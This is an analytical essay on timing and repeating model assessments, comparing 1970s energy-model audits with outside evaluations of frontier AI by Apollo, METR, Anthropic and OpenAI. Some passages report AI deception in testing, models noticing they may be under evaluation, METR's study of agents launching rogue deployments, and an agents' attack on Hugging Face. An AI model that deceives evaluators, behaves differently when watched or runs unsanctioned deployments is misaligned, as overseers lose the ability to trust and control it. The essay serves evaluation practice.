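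Apollo has tested later Claude models before release, with less clear results. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo reported much less deception than with Claude Opus 4.1. But the newer model wrote that it might be in a test in 58 percent of the scenarios, compared with 22 percent for the older one, and Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the improvement. Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. It saw so many remarks of this kind that it did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. It had received the model too late to run them, and it gave no formal assessment.

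### Judging one's own advice

Assessors who join early still risk judging their own advice. Arthur and Nance accept this risk because they want assessors to suggest approaches and alternatives at the beginning and to verify and validate the result later. An assessor who works with a team for that long may also come to share its assumptions and stop noticing them.

The simplest solution is to give the two jobs to different teams. One works alongside the developer, criticizes the design, and records the decisions. The other, which took no part in that work, judges the frozen version at the end. It can use the first team's record instead of reconstructing the developer's choices, but it should probably form its own view of the model's weak points before reading the record, or it may inherit the first team's blind spots.

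With separate teams for the early and final assessments, the final team still has to learn the model, and if both teams belong to the same firm, a harsh verdict will embarrass colleagues. For a small project, it may be more practical to limit what the early assessors say. In Sargent's 2015 version, they tell the developer what the difficulties are, and the developer can work out the remedy. That is stricter than Kresge's rule, which allowed suggestions. Even so, an assessor who approved the conceptual model has some reason not to condemn it later.

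Apollo avoided judging its own advice on Claude Opus 4 only because it never assessed the final version. Anthropic assessed that version itself, which meant judging its own fixes. If a different outside group had rerun Apollo's tests on the release candidate, no assessor would have had to judge its own advice, and users would have had an independent result for the model they were getting.

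## The case for repeated reviews instead of a single date

Rerunning Apollo's tests on the release candidate would have meant assessing Claude Opus 4 twice. Several speakers at the January 1979 symposium thought that any model in regular use needs repeated assessment, because its developers never stop changing it. According to Richels, the version of the Regionalized Electricity Model that the MIT group examined no longer really existed by the time the group finished. Early and late assessments both go out of date in this way, so choosing between them may be a mistake. On this view, a sponsor should plan a series of reviews and decide what each is for.

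The case for repeated reviews is stronger for some models than others. If a modeler builds a factory simulation in a few weeks to settle one decision, nobody needs a second review after the client has decided. But the Energy Information Administration listed more than sixty models in its annual report to Congress and used most of them for its forecasts. AI developers also keep training new versions of their models. Supporters of repeated reviews disagree mainly about whether the model's maturity, the passage of time, or an event such as a publication should set the timing.

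### Going deeper as the model matures

In his paper for the National Bureau of Standards proceedings, Kresge treated the four depths of assessment as steps in one process, with each step narrowing the scope of the next. In the audit, assessors test as many of the critical points from the overview as they can. They reserve in-depth work for the points they can settle only by changing the model's structure.

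Suppose the assessors of a coal model notice from its equations that demand for coal depends heavily on the assumed price of gas. In an audit a year later, they could have the developer vary that price. If coal demand hardly changed, they could drop the issue. If it changed a lot, and a federal agency had begun to use the model to set emission limits, they could take a copy of the model and try different equations in it.

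Kresge reserved the last step for models used in policy, so most of the money would go where mistakes could do the most harm. He also tied publication to maturity. The overview and any audit of an unfinished model would stay among the assessors, the developer and the sponsor. An audit of a mature model could be public, and an in-depth report certainly should be. This protects developers from criticism of faults they have already fixed. But the scheme relies on somebody noticing when a model starts to influence policy, which can happen early, as it did with the Wharton model. Kresge called the scheme a working hypothesis, and neither of his two cases followed it fully.

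Two recent reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's own account of the dangers its models pose, look a little like Kresge's sequence, but they covered different sections, so the deeper review did not take up the questions the lighter one left open. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed about two weeks later, and for this one Anthropic had also shared extensive non-public data. The depth of each review depended on the access METR had agreed with Anthropic at the time and had little to do with the maturity of the models.

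### Keeping the first report up to date

Richels proposed that assessors return from time to time after a full assessment. They would visit the developers, go over recent changes, have the developers produce a series of runs for validation, and check the current code and revised documentation. They would then add a supplement to the original report. The main saving is that the assessors would not have to install each new version on their own computers, which Richels described as slow and costly.

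Kresge had much the same idea. An updating audit would start from the in-depth assessment and concentrate on the features that had changed, unless the changes amounted to a completely new model. Baughman suggested a narrower follow-up after about six months, mostly to confirm his corrections.

A visit of this kind could have helped with ICF's coal model, where the MIT overview missed the change that linked later years to earlier ones. An assessor who had visited in early 1978 and asked what was new would probably have heard about it, and could have warned users in a few pages.

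Supplements can become confusing, though, because someone with the original report and five supplements has to work out which of the original criticisms still apply. Each supplement would therefore need to list the earlier findings that no longer hold, which is more work than describing what has changed.

This approach also saves less work with AI models. If ICF rewrites the coal transport part of its program, an assessor can concentrate on that part and whatever depends on it. But further training can change an AI model's behavior on tasks the developer was not trying to affect, so an assessor cannot safely test only the behavior the developer meant to change. The assessor can reuse last year's tests and knowledge of the developer, but has to run most of the tests again. This may still take fairly little work when a computer can run and score the tests, but it takes a lot when experts have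 to read the answers.

### Tying reviews to publication

Lady, who ran the office that assessed the Energy Information Administration's models, wanted to assess the versions used for each annual report to Congress. The agency already organized much of its model development around that report, and he proposed putting documentation on the same schedule. The assessors would then have a definite version to examine without asking anyone to stop work, and they would be examining the numbers that people were asking about. Lady pointed out that most readers of the annual report never meet the modelers, so they depend on documentation and assessments to understand the results.

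Lady called this a partial solution, and his experience suggests why. Six to nine months into the agency's assessment program, the documentation was so deficient that the assessors had not yet moved on to any other topic. He expected it to be a year or more before any model had gone through every check. At that pace, the next annual report would come out before the assessors had finished with the last one. The agency could assess a few models each year and take the rest in turn, but some forecasts would go unexamined for several years.

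METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a modern version of Lady's proposal. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment of the risks from automated research and development. The review METR published in November covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then. Because the date is fixed, Anthropic cannot object that METR reviewed a different version. The review came out about sixteen weeks after that date, which is soon enough to hold Anthropic to account for its judgment but probably too late to affect how it used the July models.

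### Tying reviews to what the model can reach

A developer can also hold a review whenever it is about to give a model more access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model must pass a safety review, which also covers the safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

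During research, OpenAI keeps a model in isolated systems. Once staff start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing that, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of staff using the company's coding assistant. OpenAI runs further tests before release, including third-party tests for its most capable models.

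The review before staff use is the important addition. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement.

However, these are mainly OpenAI's reviews of its own work. In the Japanese account, outsiders test the model only before release, so the scheme is better evidence about when to hold a review than about who should do it. The timing would still make sense if an outside assessor also took part before staff use.

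A long stretch of training also comes before the first of these reviews. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company wants these documents to become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it describes this as an aspiration. If developers wrote them, a third party would have something specific to examine while a model was still in training.

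### METR's review of four companies

METR went further by assessing companies rather than individual models. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer periodically and combine the results into a public account of the industry. The first attempt, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR combined this with its own tests, published sources and the findings of a separate exercise inside Anthropic.

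METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing or giving permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date. The report came out on May 19, about nine weeks after the window closed.

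METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, which is a good reason to repeat the assessment. Because the systems kept changing, METR chose a fixed period, and its conclusion applies to whatever the companies were running during that time.

METR considers this approach much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model at its public release. That seems right for those risks, because they depend on how a company monitors and uses its models as well as on the models themselves. The approach is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a newly released model suits a particular job. METR has also continued to assess individual models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations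 of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both in partnership with the developers.

Regular reviews also work only if companies keep taking part. In the pilot, a company could leave without any public notice until it had approved the use of its information. This may have helped persuade all four to join an untested process. But if the same rule applied to later reviews, a company could skip a bad year, and readers might assume that METR had never asked it to take part.

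The agents' attack on Hugging Face shows another limit of scheduled reviews, since it happened between the first round and the next, which METR had tentatively set for late 2026. METR sensibly investigated without waiting for that date, but its investigation was a response to the attack rather than a scheduled review.

### Money and staff

Repeated reviews need people who stay from one review to the next. Richels described how permanent staff at the MIT laboratory carried experience from one assessment to another, while specialists joined for a particular model. A sponsor can pay the specialists by the project, but the permanent staff also need funding between projects.

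METR estimated in late 2025 that risk assessment, one of its three main lines of work, could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. It accepts no payment for its assessments, although some companies give it free use of their models, so it needs donors. A series of reviews could therefore end because a donor lost interest, even if everyone agreed they were useful. Reviews also take up developers' time. Baughman and his colleagues spent a good deal of unpaid time on a single assessment, and an annual one would have been a considerable burden on a small university team.

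Kresge would reply that later rounds cost very little extra. This was a prediction, since the MIT group had only just completed its first two cases. It is plausible for an energy model if the same people return and the structure has changed little, but less so if the people who learned the code have left.

Richels also answered that a permanent team can assess and compare competing models. He noted that many of the weaknesses the MIT group found in the Regionalized Electricity Model were common to most electricity models, so a report on one model alone could discredit it unfairly. METR was in a good position to make comparisons because it had information from four companies at once, but it tried not to invite comparisons. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected some of its decisions. A series of reviews gives an assessor who hopes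 to be invited back more reason to be tactful.

### Leaving the hard questions until next time

An assessor who knows that another review is coming can put off the hardest question, and the next assessor can do the same. The overview's unanswered question about the supply submodel of the Regionalized Electricity Model is a small example. A single assessment with a deadline at least pressures the assessor to reach a verdict.

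A single assessment can also leave a hard question open, with nobody due to come back to it. To avoid this, assessors could carry Kresge's list of critical points from one round to the next and state whether they had settled each point and, if not, why. If an open point affects a decision that is about to be made, they should say that the model is not yet fit for that use, because the next round would come too late to help the person making the decision.

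METR acknowledged that it had not designed its pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wanted clearer standards in future for what companies should disclose. These limitations are acceptable in a first round but would be much less so in a fourth.

### When to do a full assessment

A plan for repeated reviews still needs a rule for when a light review is not enough. Kresge's exception for a "completely new model" is too vague to be that rule, because the developer will usually decide whether a model is new. The size of a change is not a reliable guide either, since a few extra constraints can alter every forecast for later years.

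Most AI companies with a safety policy address when to evaluate their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a schedule for evaluations as one of these elements, such as during training and before and after deployment. But a schedule does not determine how thorough each evaluation has to be.

A better test might be how much the results have changed. At each visit, the assessors could have the developer repeat a fixed set of runs, then do a full assessment if the results had shifted by more than an agreed amount. This would have had a fair chance of catching ICF's change if the runs included forecasts for later years. For AI models, the assessors should keep some tests secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass them. Two other triggers seem worth writing down in advance: a new use with serious consequences, which was Kresge's reason for in-depth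 work, and an increase in what the model can reach, as in OpenAI's reviews. A serious incident should also count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already includes investigations of such incidents among the sources for its risk assessments.

The sponsor probably needs both regular review dates and a list of events that trigger extra reviews. With regular dates, assessors examine the model even when the developer thinks nothing important has changed. With the list of events, they can examine it before the next scheduled date. Neither determines when the first review should take place, and a sponsor who can afford only one assessment still has to choose between an early date and a late one.

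## What assessors can learn from thin documentation and a changing model

Kresge audited the Wharton Annual Energy Model while its builders were still writing the programs, and afterward he thought this was one of the best times to do it. An assessor who starts that early has less to read than one who waits, and some of it will be out of date within days. Whether Kresge was right depends a lot on which documents are missing and how long the findings stay true.

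### Why documents lag behind the model

A developer cannot document a model before deciding how it should work. Suppose a team is trying out two equations for how much gas factories use. Documenting both properly might take a week, and the team will discard one, so it waits until it has chosen. By then the team is busy with another part of the model, and only two or three people remember the reasons for the choice.

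A model's builders can manage without documents for a long time. In the National Bureau of Standards proceedings, Goldman and Gruhl treat the builders' know-how as part of the model, as indispensable as the code or the documentation. Outsiders lack that know-how even when a model is in regular use. After the Energy Information Administration transferred its main forecasting system to Texas A&M University, Roger Glassey, who ran the agency's applied analysis, concluded that competent new users could not get such a large model running from computer tapes and written documents alone, as quoted by Wood and Mason.

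Writing documentation also takes up the model builders' time, and sponsors have not always wanted to pay for it. Wood and Mason describe a 1976 workshop at which nearly every speaker called for better documentation. Others answered that nobody read the existing documents and that users didn't really want them, whatever they said. Both complaints were probably fair, since an official waiting for a forecast has little use for an annotated program, but an assessor can't do much without one.

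Wood and Mason wanted the officers in charge of a model's development and its evaluation to draw up a documentation plan together for each project. This would at least put the assessor's needs into the budget before the money runs out. Documentation would still lag behind the model, because no plan can make a developer describe an unsettled design.

### Which documents exist early

Goldman and Gruhl's division of documentation by reader is useful here because a project does not produce everything at the same time.

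| Reader | What the reader needs | What an unfinished project can usually offer |
|---|---|---|
| User, who relies on the results | Purpose, capabilities, main assumptions, general account of the data, help with interpreting results, cost of use | Purpose, planned uses and main assumptions |
| Operator, who runs the program | Running instructions, input and output formats, enough of the program's logic to modify it | Almost nothing |
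| Analyst, who examines the model | Exact equations, source of every data input, annotated code | Draft equations and some of the data |

The last column is approximate. It follows the order in which Wood and Mason expected documents to appear, and individual projects will differ.

The Energy Information Administration's interim standards divided the same material into five documents. A summary of a page or two described the model for outsiders. A "methodology description" explained why the developer had chosen the model's structure over the alternatives, and a "model description" set out the equations and data. A fourth document explained how to apply the model and interpret its results. The fifth, the "user's guide", was for operators, since it covered file names and commands.

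An early assessor should ask for the methodology description. Developers know the reasons for a choice best when they make it, so a rough description written then may be more accurate than a polished one written two years later. The user's guide can wait, because the agency expected it to need frequent revision even for working models, and an early version would mostly be wasted effort.

Wood and Mason also worked out what an assessor could judge from the material available at each stage. With only a statement of the model's objectives, the assessor can offer little more than an independent opinion. Once the developer has written out the equations and a research plan, the assessor can judge the model's structure, and then its content once the database is available. The assessor needs research results to judge the model's predictions, and a working model to verify the program and find out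 how usable it is.

Assessors can fill some gaps in the documentation by talking to the modelers. Wood and Mason thought that modelers could explain a decision better if asked soon after making it, and that an assessor's questions might lead them to write more down.

But builders can only report the assumptions they know about. James Sweeney of the Energy Modeling Forum, a Stanford group that compared models, gave an example in the National Bureau of Standards proceedings. Several coal models disagreed about the geographic pattern of their results, and the participants traced the difference to one model that implicitly assumed a monopoly in coal supply. Its builder had not realized this, so the assumption could be found only by running the models and comparing their results, not through an interview or even a complete set of documents.

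### Kresge's audit of the Wharton model

The Wharton team was changing its model every day when Kresge arrived. He compared assessing it to trying to hit "a moving, and sometimes dimly perceived, target", because a criticism that was valid one day could be wrong the next.

The documents were sparse and often out of date. The verbal descriptions were quite general, but the team had documented the mathematical relationships well and had statistical measures of how closely individual equations fitted the data. Nobody had yet had a chance to check whether the whole model could reproduce past years, or how much its results changed when the inputs changed. The unfinished computer programs had virtually no documentation.

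With so little documentation, Kresge skipped the overview and went straight to experiments. Only the developers at Wharton could operate the model, so they carried out about a dozen runs solely for the audit. The assessors designed these runs in consultation with them. Kresge was present for the runs, and the developers explained exactly how they had set up each one.

Kresge needed this explanation because the way an analyst sets up a run can change its outcome. For example, an analyst could represent an oil tax as a higher price for consumers or as a lower return for producers, and the two versions might give quite different forecasts. With good operator documentation, Kresge could have looked up which version the staff had used, but without it he had to be in the room. He also learned a great deal from talking with the staff about how they might run the experiments.

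He finished the audit report within two months. Because it described a preliminary version, only the modelers and EPRI received it. Kresge thought the work had been fast enough for the team to use the findings during development. He wrote that assessing such a rapidly changing model could be very frustrating, but that assessment at this stage was likely to bring some of its greatest benefits.

The audit is good evidence that an outsider can examine an unfinished model in a reasonable time. However, it depended on the developers cooperating and the equations being on paper. If the equations had been as poorly documented as the programs, Kresge would have had a dozen sets of results and little to explain them with.

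Kresge's claim about benefits has less support. His account of the audit describes the procedure carefully but doesn't name any faults he found or changes the Wharton team made in response. Richels wrote that the MIT assessments had played an important role in EPRI's use of both the Wharton model and the Regionalized Electricity Model, but EPRI had paid for the work and Richels was responsible for it. Because the report's circulation was restricted, outsiders couldn't check whether the audit had been worth doing. One audit also can't show whether Kresge would have found more or less a year later.

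A dozen runs could not verify the programs either, but a remark by Michael Manove of Boston University at the same symposium suggests they could expose some serious errors. Manove, who was helping MIT assess ICF's coal model, argued that the world is fairly continuous, so if a price changes by half a percent and a quantity changes by a factor of forty, something in the model must be wrong. An assessor can make this check with almost no documentation, though it won't show where the mistake is.

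### What freezing a version gains and loses

Daily changes to a model make even a simple experiment hard to interpret. Suppose the staff run a model on Monday with a low oil price and on Tuesday with a high one, and coal use doubles. The cause may be the oil price or an equation that somebody rewrote on Monday evening. It is unclear from Kresge's account whether the Wharton staff held their program fixed between runs. An assessor who freezes a version can rule out the second explanation and repeat a surprising run to make sure it wasn't a mistake.

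The developer can keep working after a model is frozen, because the assessor needs only a copy that stays the same, with its data and documents. But the two versions then diverge, and the assessor may spend days investigating a fault that the developer has already repaired, as happened with the coding error in the Regionalized Electricity Model.

Wood and Mason report a compromise that came out of the MIT work. The developer could make changes at first, particularly to correct errors the assessors had found while reading, but the parties would "lock up" a standard version before the experiments began. This suits a fairly mature model, where reading and experimenting are separate stages. It would not have helped Kresge much, because he had so little to read.

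Baughman was completely satisfied with assessing the code as first handed over when a model's structure and data were well settled, but he hesitated to recommend this for a model that was still a research tool. This suggests that the freeze should be shorter when the model is less settled. Two weeks might be long enough for a dozen runs, and the developer's version would not change much in that time.

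Assessors can also examine the parts of a model that change least. Wood and Mason observed that policy models evolve continually, while the research results and concepts behind them tend to be more stable. They wanted evaluators to give these components as much attention as the assembled system. For example, an estimate of how much households cut their electricity use when prices rise might stay in a model through ten revisions. A criticism of that estimate would remain useful throughout, while a criticism of the model's forecast for 1990 might be out of date after the next revision. Examining these components is probably the best use of an early assessor's time, and it doesn't require access to the unfinished programs.

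### What replaces documents for an AI model

Freezing an AI model is technically easy because every checkpoint is already a fixed copy, but documenting the model is harder. A developer can write down how it trained a model but does not yet know everything the model will do, so outsiders who test a new model rely partly on the developer's answers to their questions.

METR sends developers a list of such questions, which it first used with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For example, assessors cannot tell from a test score whether the developer has an internal tool that makes the model perform much better, or whether training gave the model a reason to hide its reasoning.

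METR tested OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that it was not relying on the model for critical safety work. METR assumed these statements were true and did not independently verify them.

A developer's written answer is a weaker basis than documentation that an assessor can check against the code. The public also sees less of it than the assessor does. Lucas Sato of METR explained that the published GPT-5 evaluation left out some details and the exact wording of the checklist. A written answer is still better than nothing, because if it later turns out to be false, there is a record of what the developer said.

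Assessors can get instructions for operating an AI model much earlier than they would for an energy model. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave outside assessors of GPT-5.6 Sol a guide to setting up its coding tool, along with updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. A developer has to provide something like this if it wants outsiders to run the model properly. Such material is much less likely to satisfy Goldman and Gruhl's analyst, who wants enough information to replicate everything.

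### Two reviews of one risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave METR an unusually full document to examine, but the document was about to change. One section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

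METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) began on March 6, when Anthropic shared a non-public supplement containing the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and it had their answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.

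Through the correspondence, METR learned of an error it could not have found in the risk report alone. Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic had followed up with each one. Anthropic now told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was therefore that fifteen employees put the chance below 50 percent and one employee's view was unclear.

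METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27, it shared two finished versions. METR based the original on the risk report as it stood that day, and the updated version on how it expected the report to read after Anthropic's corrections. In the updated version, METR dropped its complaint about the miscounted answer and a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when describing the improvements. METR recommended the original to readers and said it would review the section again if the actual changes materially affected its opinions.

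Publishing both versions was a good solution. Readers can see what was wrong with the first document, and Anthropic gets credit for agreeing to fix it. If METR had published only the updated review, the survey summary would have looked more accurate than it was when Anthropic first relied on it. Reviewing corrections that nobody has made yet is a little odd, though. In March, METR (2026) had also issued two reviews of a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but that time it had the revised document. That seems safer, since a correction can differ from what was promised.

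The more serious criticisms appeared in both versions because rewording could not fix them. The lowest answer employees could choose on the key question covered every probability from zero to just under 50 percent, so it could hardly establish that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Neither came from the document under review, and the record of use did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

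The review also stated that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had while it and METR were working on a description of another model.

### How far results carry over between checkpoints

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the Wharton problem over a shorter period. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results from that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. METR's published results all came from after the warning, except for findings it clearly attributed to an early checkpoint.

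Some of the early work was still useful. METR had read many of the early checkpoint's failed attempts and found that several tasks were faulty, for example because the instructions were ambiguous. It used this finding to check the final model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. An assessor can carry this sort of finding to the next checkpoint fairly safely, because it concerns the test rather than the model.

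METR also tries to write conclusions that will cover later models. It had decided that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain severe risks. "Incremental" meant an improvement no bigger than the one from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it could access. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max qualified when compared with GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. But METR recognized that this definition was somewhat circular, because an assessor has to test the new model to find out whether the old conclusion covers it. In future, METR intended to use limits such as calendar time or the amount of computing power.

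METR's new conclusion therefore covered only the next six months. Using aggressive assumptions about continued improvement, METR projected a time horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which it still considered too low for the risks it was studying. It warned that a breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend. Limiting a finding to a set period makes sense for abilities that improve fairly steadily. It is less suitable for traits such as willingness to deceive, which a change in the training examples may alter quickly, as Anthropic expected when it corrected the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

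Average scores can also hide changes in how a model fails. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model whose developers froze a final candidate before testing it on prompts they had kept sealed. The candidate made 16 exactly correct calls to outside tools, compared with 14 for an earlier checkpoint, and scored slightly higher on translation in both directions. But when the developers read its answers, they found that some earlier failures had gone and new ones had appeared. An earlier list of failures can therefore go out of date even while scores improve, although the evidence is the developers' own comparison of one small model and does not show how often this happens in large models.

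Some developers repeat their checks for this reason or a similar one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a fully open multilingual model whose developers evaluate every release candidate by hand and can block a release based on the results. They also give independent third parties early access. They don't publish their criteria for the manual evaluation because the criteria could help people misuse the model, so outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the evaluation is.

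If an assessor has time for only a few tests on the final version, the failures found in earlier checkpoints are a good place to start, even though the developer may have fixed them. A clean early result is less help in choosing tests, because it doesn't indicate what later training might have broken.

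## What it costs to assess parts that are later discarded

An early assessor may spend two weeks on equations that the developer then replaces, while a late one may find a serious fault only after the developer has built other parts around it. Which timing wastes more work depends mostly on how likely the developer is to keep each part, and on how much more work a late repair takes than an early one.

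### A cost comparison for one component

Suppose a sponsor is deciding whether to pay for a review of one component now, while the developer may still drop it, or near the end of the project. The table shows the effort in person-days, and all the numbers are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cost of assessing the component | 10 |
| q | Chance that the component survives into the final model | varies |
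| u | Cost of rechecking it later if it survives | 2 |
| p | Chance that it contains a serious fault | 0.3 |
| d | Chance that a review finds the fault | 0.8 |
| e | Cost of an early repair | 5 |
| l | Cost of a late repair | 50 |

With an early review, the sponsor always pays a. If the component survives, somebody has to recheck it, which adds qu on average. The review finds a serious fault with probability pd, and the repair then costs e. The expected cost is:

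early = a + qu + pde

A late assessor never sees the components that the developer has dropped, so the sponsor pays only for those that survive:

late = q(a + pdl)

Early review is cheaper when:

a(1 − q) + qu < pd(ql − e)

The left side is the extra assessment work from starting early, and the right side is the expected saving on repairs. The early repair cost e is not multiplied by q because the developer may repair a component and later drop it.

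If the component has a 60 percent chance of surviving, early review takes 10 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 12.4 person-days and late review takes 0.6 × (10 + 12) = 13.2. At 50 percent, early review takes 12.2 and late review takes 11. The two require the same amount of work at 56 percent. Nobody can estimate an equation's chance of surviving that precisely, and in both cases the difference is about a day, so with these numbers a sponsor needn't worry much about the choice.

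That changes if the fault can do harm in the meantime. Suppose it causes damage worth 5 person-days before the late review, perhaps because someone uses the preliminary results, as the Wharton team did. An early review would prevent this in the 24 percent of cases where there is a fault and the assessor finds it, so waiting adds 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 person-days. The damage happens whether or not the developer later drops the component, so the chance of its being dropped doesn't reduce this figure. If the component has a 50 percent chance of survival, late review now comes to 12.2 person-days, the same as early review.

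### What the comparison leaves out

The formula assumes that an early assessor is as good at finding faults as a late one, which is doubtful when the documents are thin. If the early assessor's chance of finding the fault is only 0.5, early review appears to take less work, but only because it leads to fewer repairs. The sponsor therefore has to count the faults that the early assessor misses and a late one would have found. If each of these takes 50 person-days to repair when it is found later, early review takes 14.65 person-days at a survival chance of 60 percent, and the survival chance at which early and late review take equal work rises from 56 to about 69 percent.

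The formula also uses the same number of person-days for an assessment at either date. David Wood concludes that complete assessments of finished models are extremely costly, which suggests that a late assessor may need more time. If the late assessment took 12 person-days instead of 10, the totals for the two dates at even odds would be nearly equal, at 12.2 and 12 person-days.

More importantly, the comparison omits dates in between, which a sponsor can often choose. If the developer is trying out two designs and will keep one, the sponsor could wait for that choice and have the chosen design reviewed before the programmers build anything on it. If that design is certain to stay and a repair at that point takes 10 person-days, this review takes 0.5 × (10 + 2 + 2.4) = 7.2 person-days for each design tried, much less than either 12.2 or 11. Assuming the design will stay is generous, since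 developers do change their minds after choosing. Still, when a project has a clear decision to wait for, the best time for a review is probably just after it.

### Whether repairs become more expensive with delay

In the example, a late repair costs ten times as much as an early one, and the result depends heavily on this ratio. If the other invented numbers stay the same, early review is cheaper only when a part's chance of survival is above the figure in the second column.

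| Cost of a late repair compared with an early one | Survival chance needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Early review is never cheaper |
| 3 times | 97 percent |
| 5 times | 80 percent |
| 10 times | 56 percent |
| 100 times | 9 percent |

The belief that delay makes repairs much more expensive comes largely from Barry Boehm, who collected data from large software projects in the 1970s. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) quotes the estimates from his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. By these estimates, fixing an error during preliminary design costs 5 times as much as fixing it while writing the requirements. The cost rises to 10 times as much during detailed design, 20 times during coding, 40 times during system testing and 100 times once the software is in operation.

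Boehm later softened this claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than during requirements and design, but only about 5 times more expensive for small, noncritical systems. They also thought good design could lower the ratio considerably, even in large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small, separate modules.

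*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and engineering tools. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median duration of about two months. Developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which they introduced and removed each defect.

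The median requirements error took 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review, 10 in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. These differences were not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for errors from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. Among the slower cases, at the 90th percentile, Menzies and colleagues again found no increase greater than threefold.

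They were also unimpressed by the older evidence. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. They found nine sources based on real project data, but could no longer access most of the data. One later report listed nine "studies" of the effect in a table, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

This is a good reason not to assume a ratio of 100, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method meant to remove errors early, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. The data also stop at delivery, where Boehm's ratio is highest. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may persist in very large or complex systems.

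The time they report per defect includes the time spent finding it, which the cost comparison counts separately under a. They also report medians and 90th percentiles, but a sponsor's total repair cost depends on the average. If one error in a hundred takes three months to repair, it will hardly affect the median but could easily double the average.

Some older NASA figures fall between the two positions. In *Methodology Evaluation*, Page reports on four projects that produced ground software for satellites. On the two most recent, errors found after acceptance testing began cost 4.4 to 4.9 times as much to correct as those found before. Across all four projects, errors found in operation cost roughly 7 to 10 times as much as those found in coding. However, the errors found last may have been the hardest ones, and would perhaps have been expensive to correct at any time. Menzies and colleagues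 at least separated errors by the phase that produced them, though they couldn't observe the same error at two dates either.

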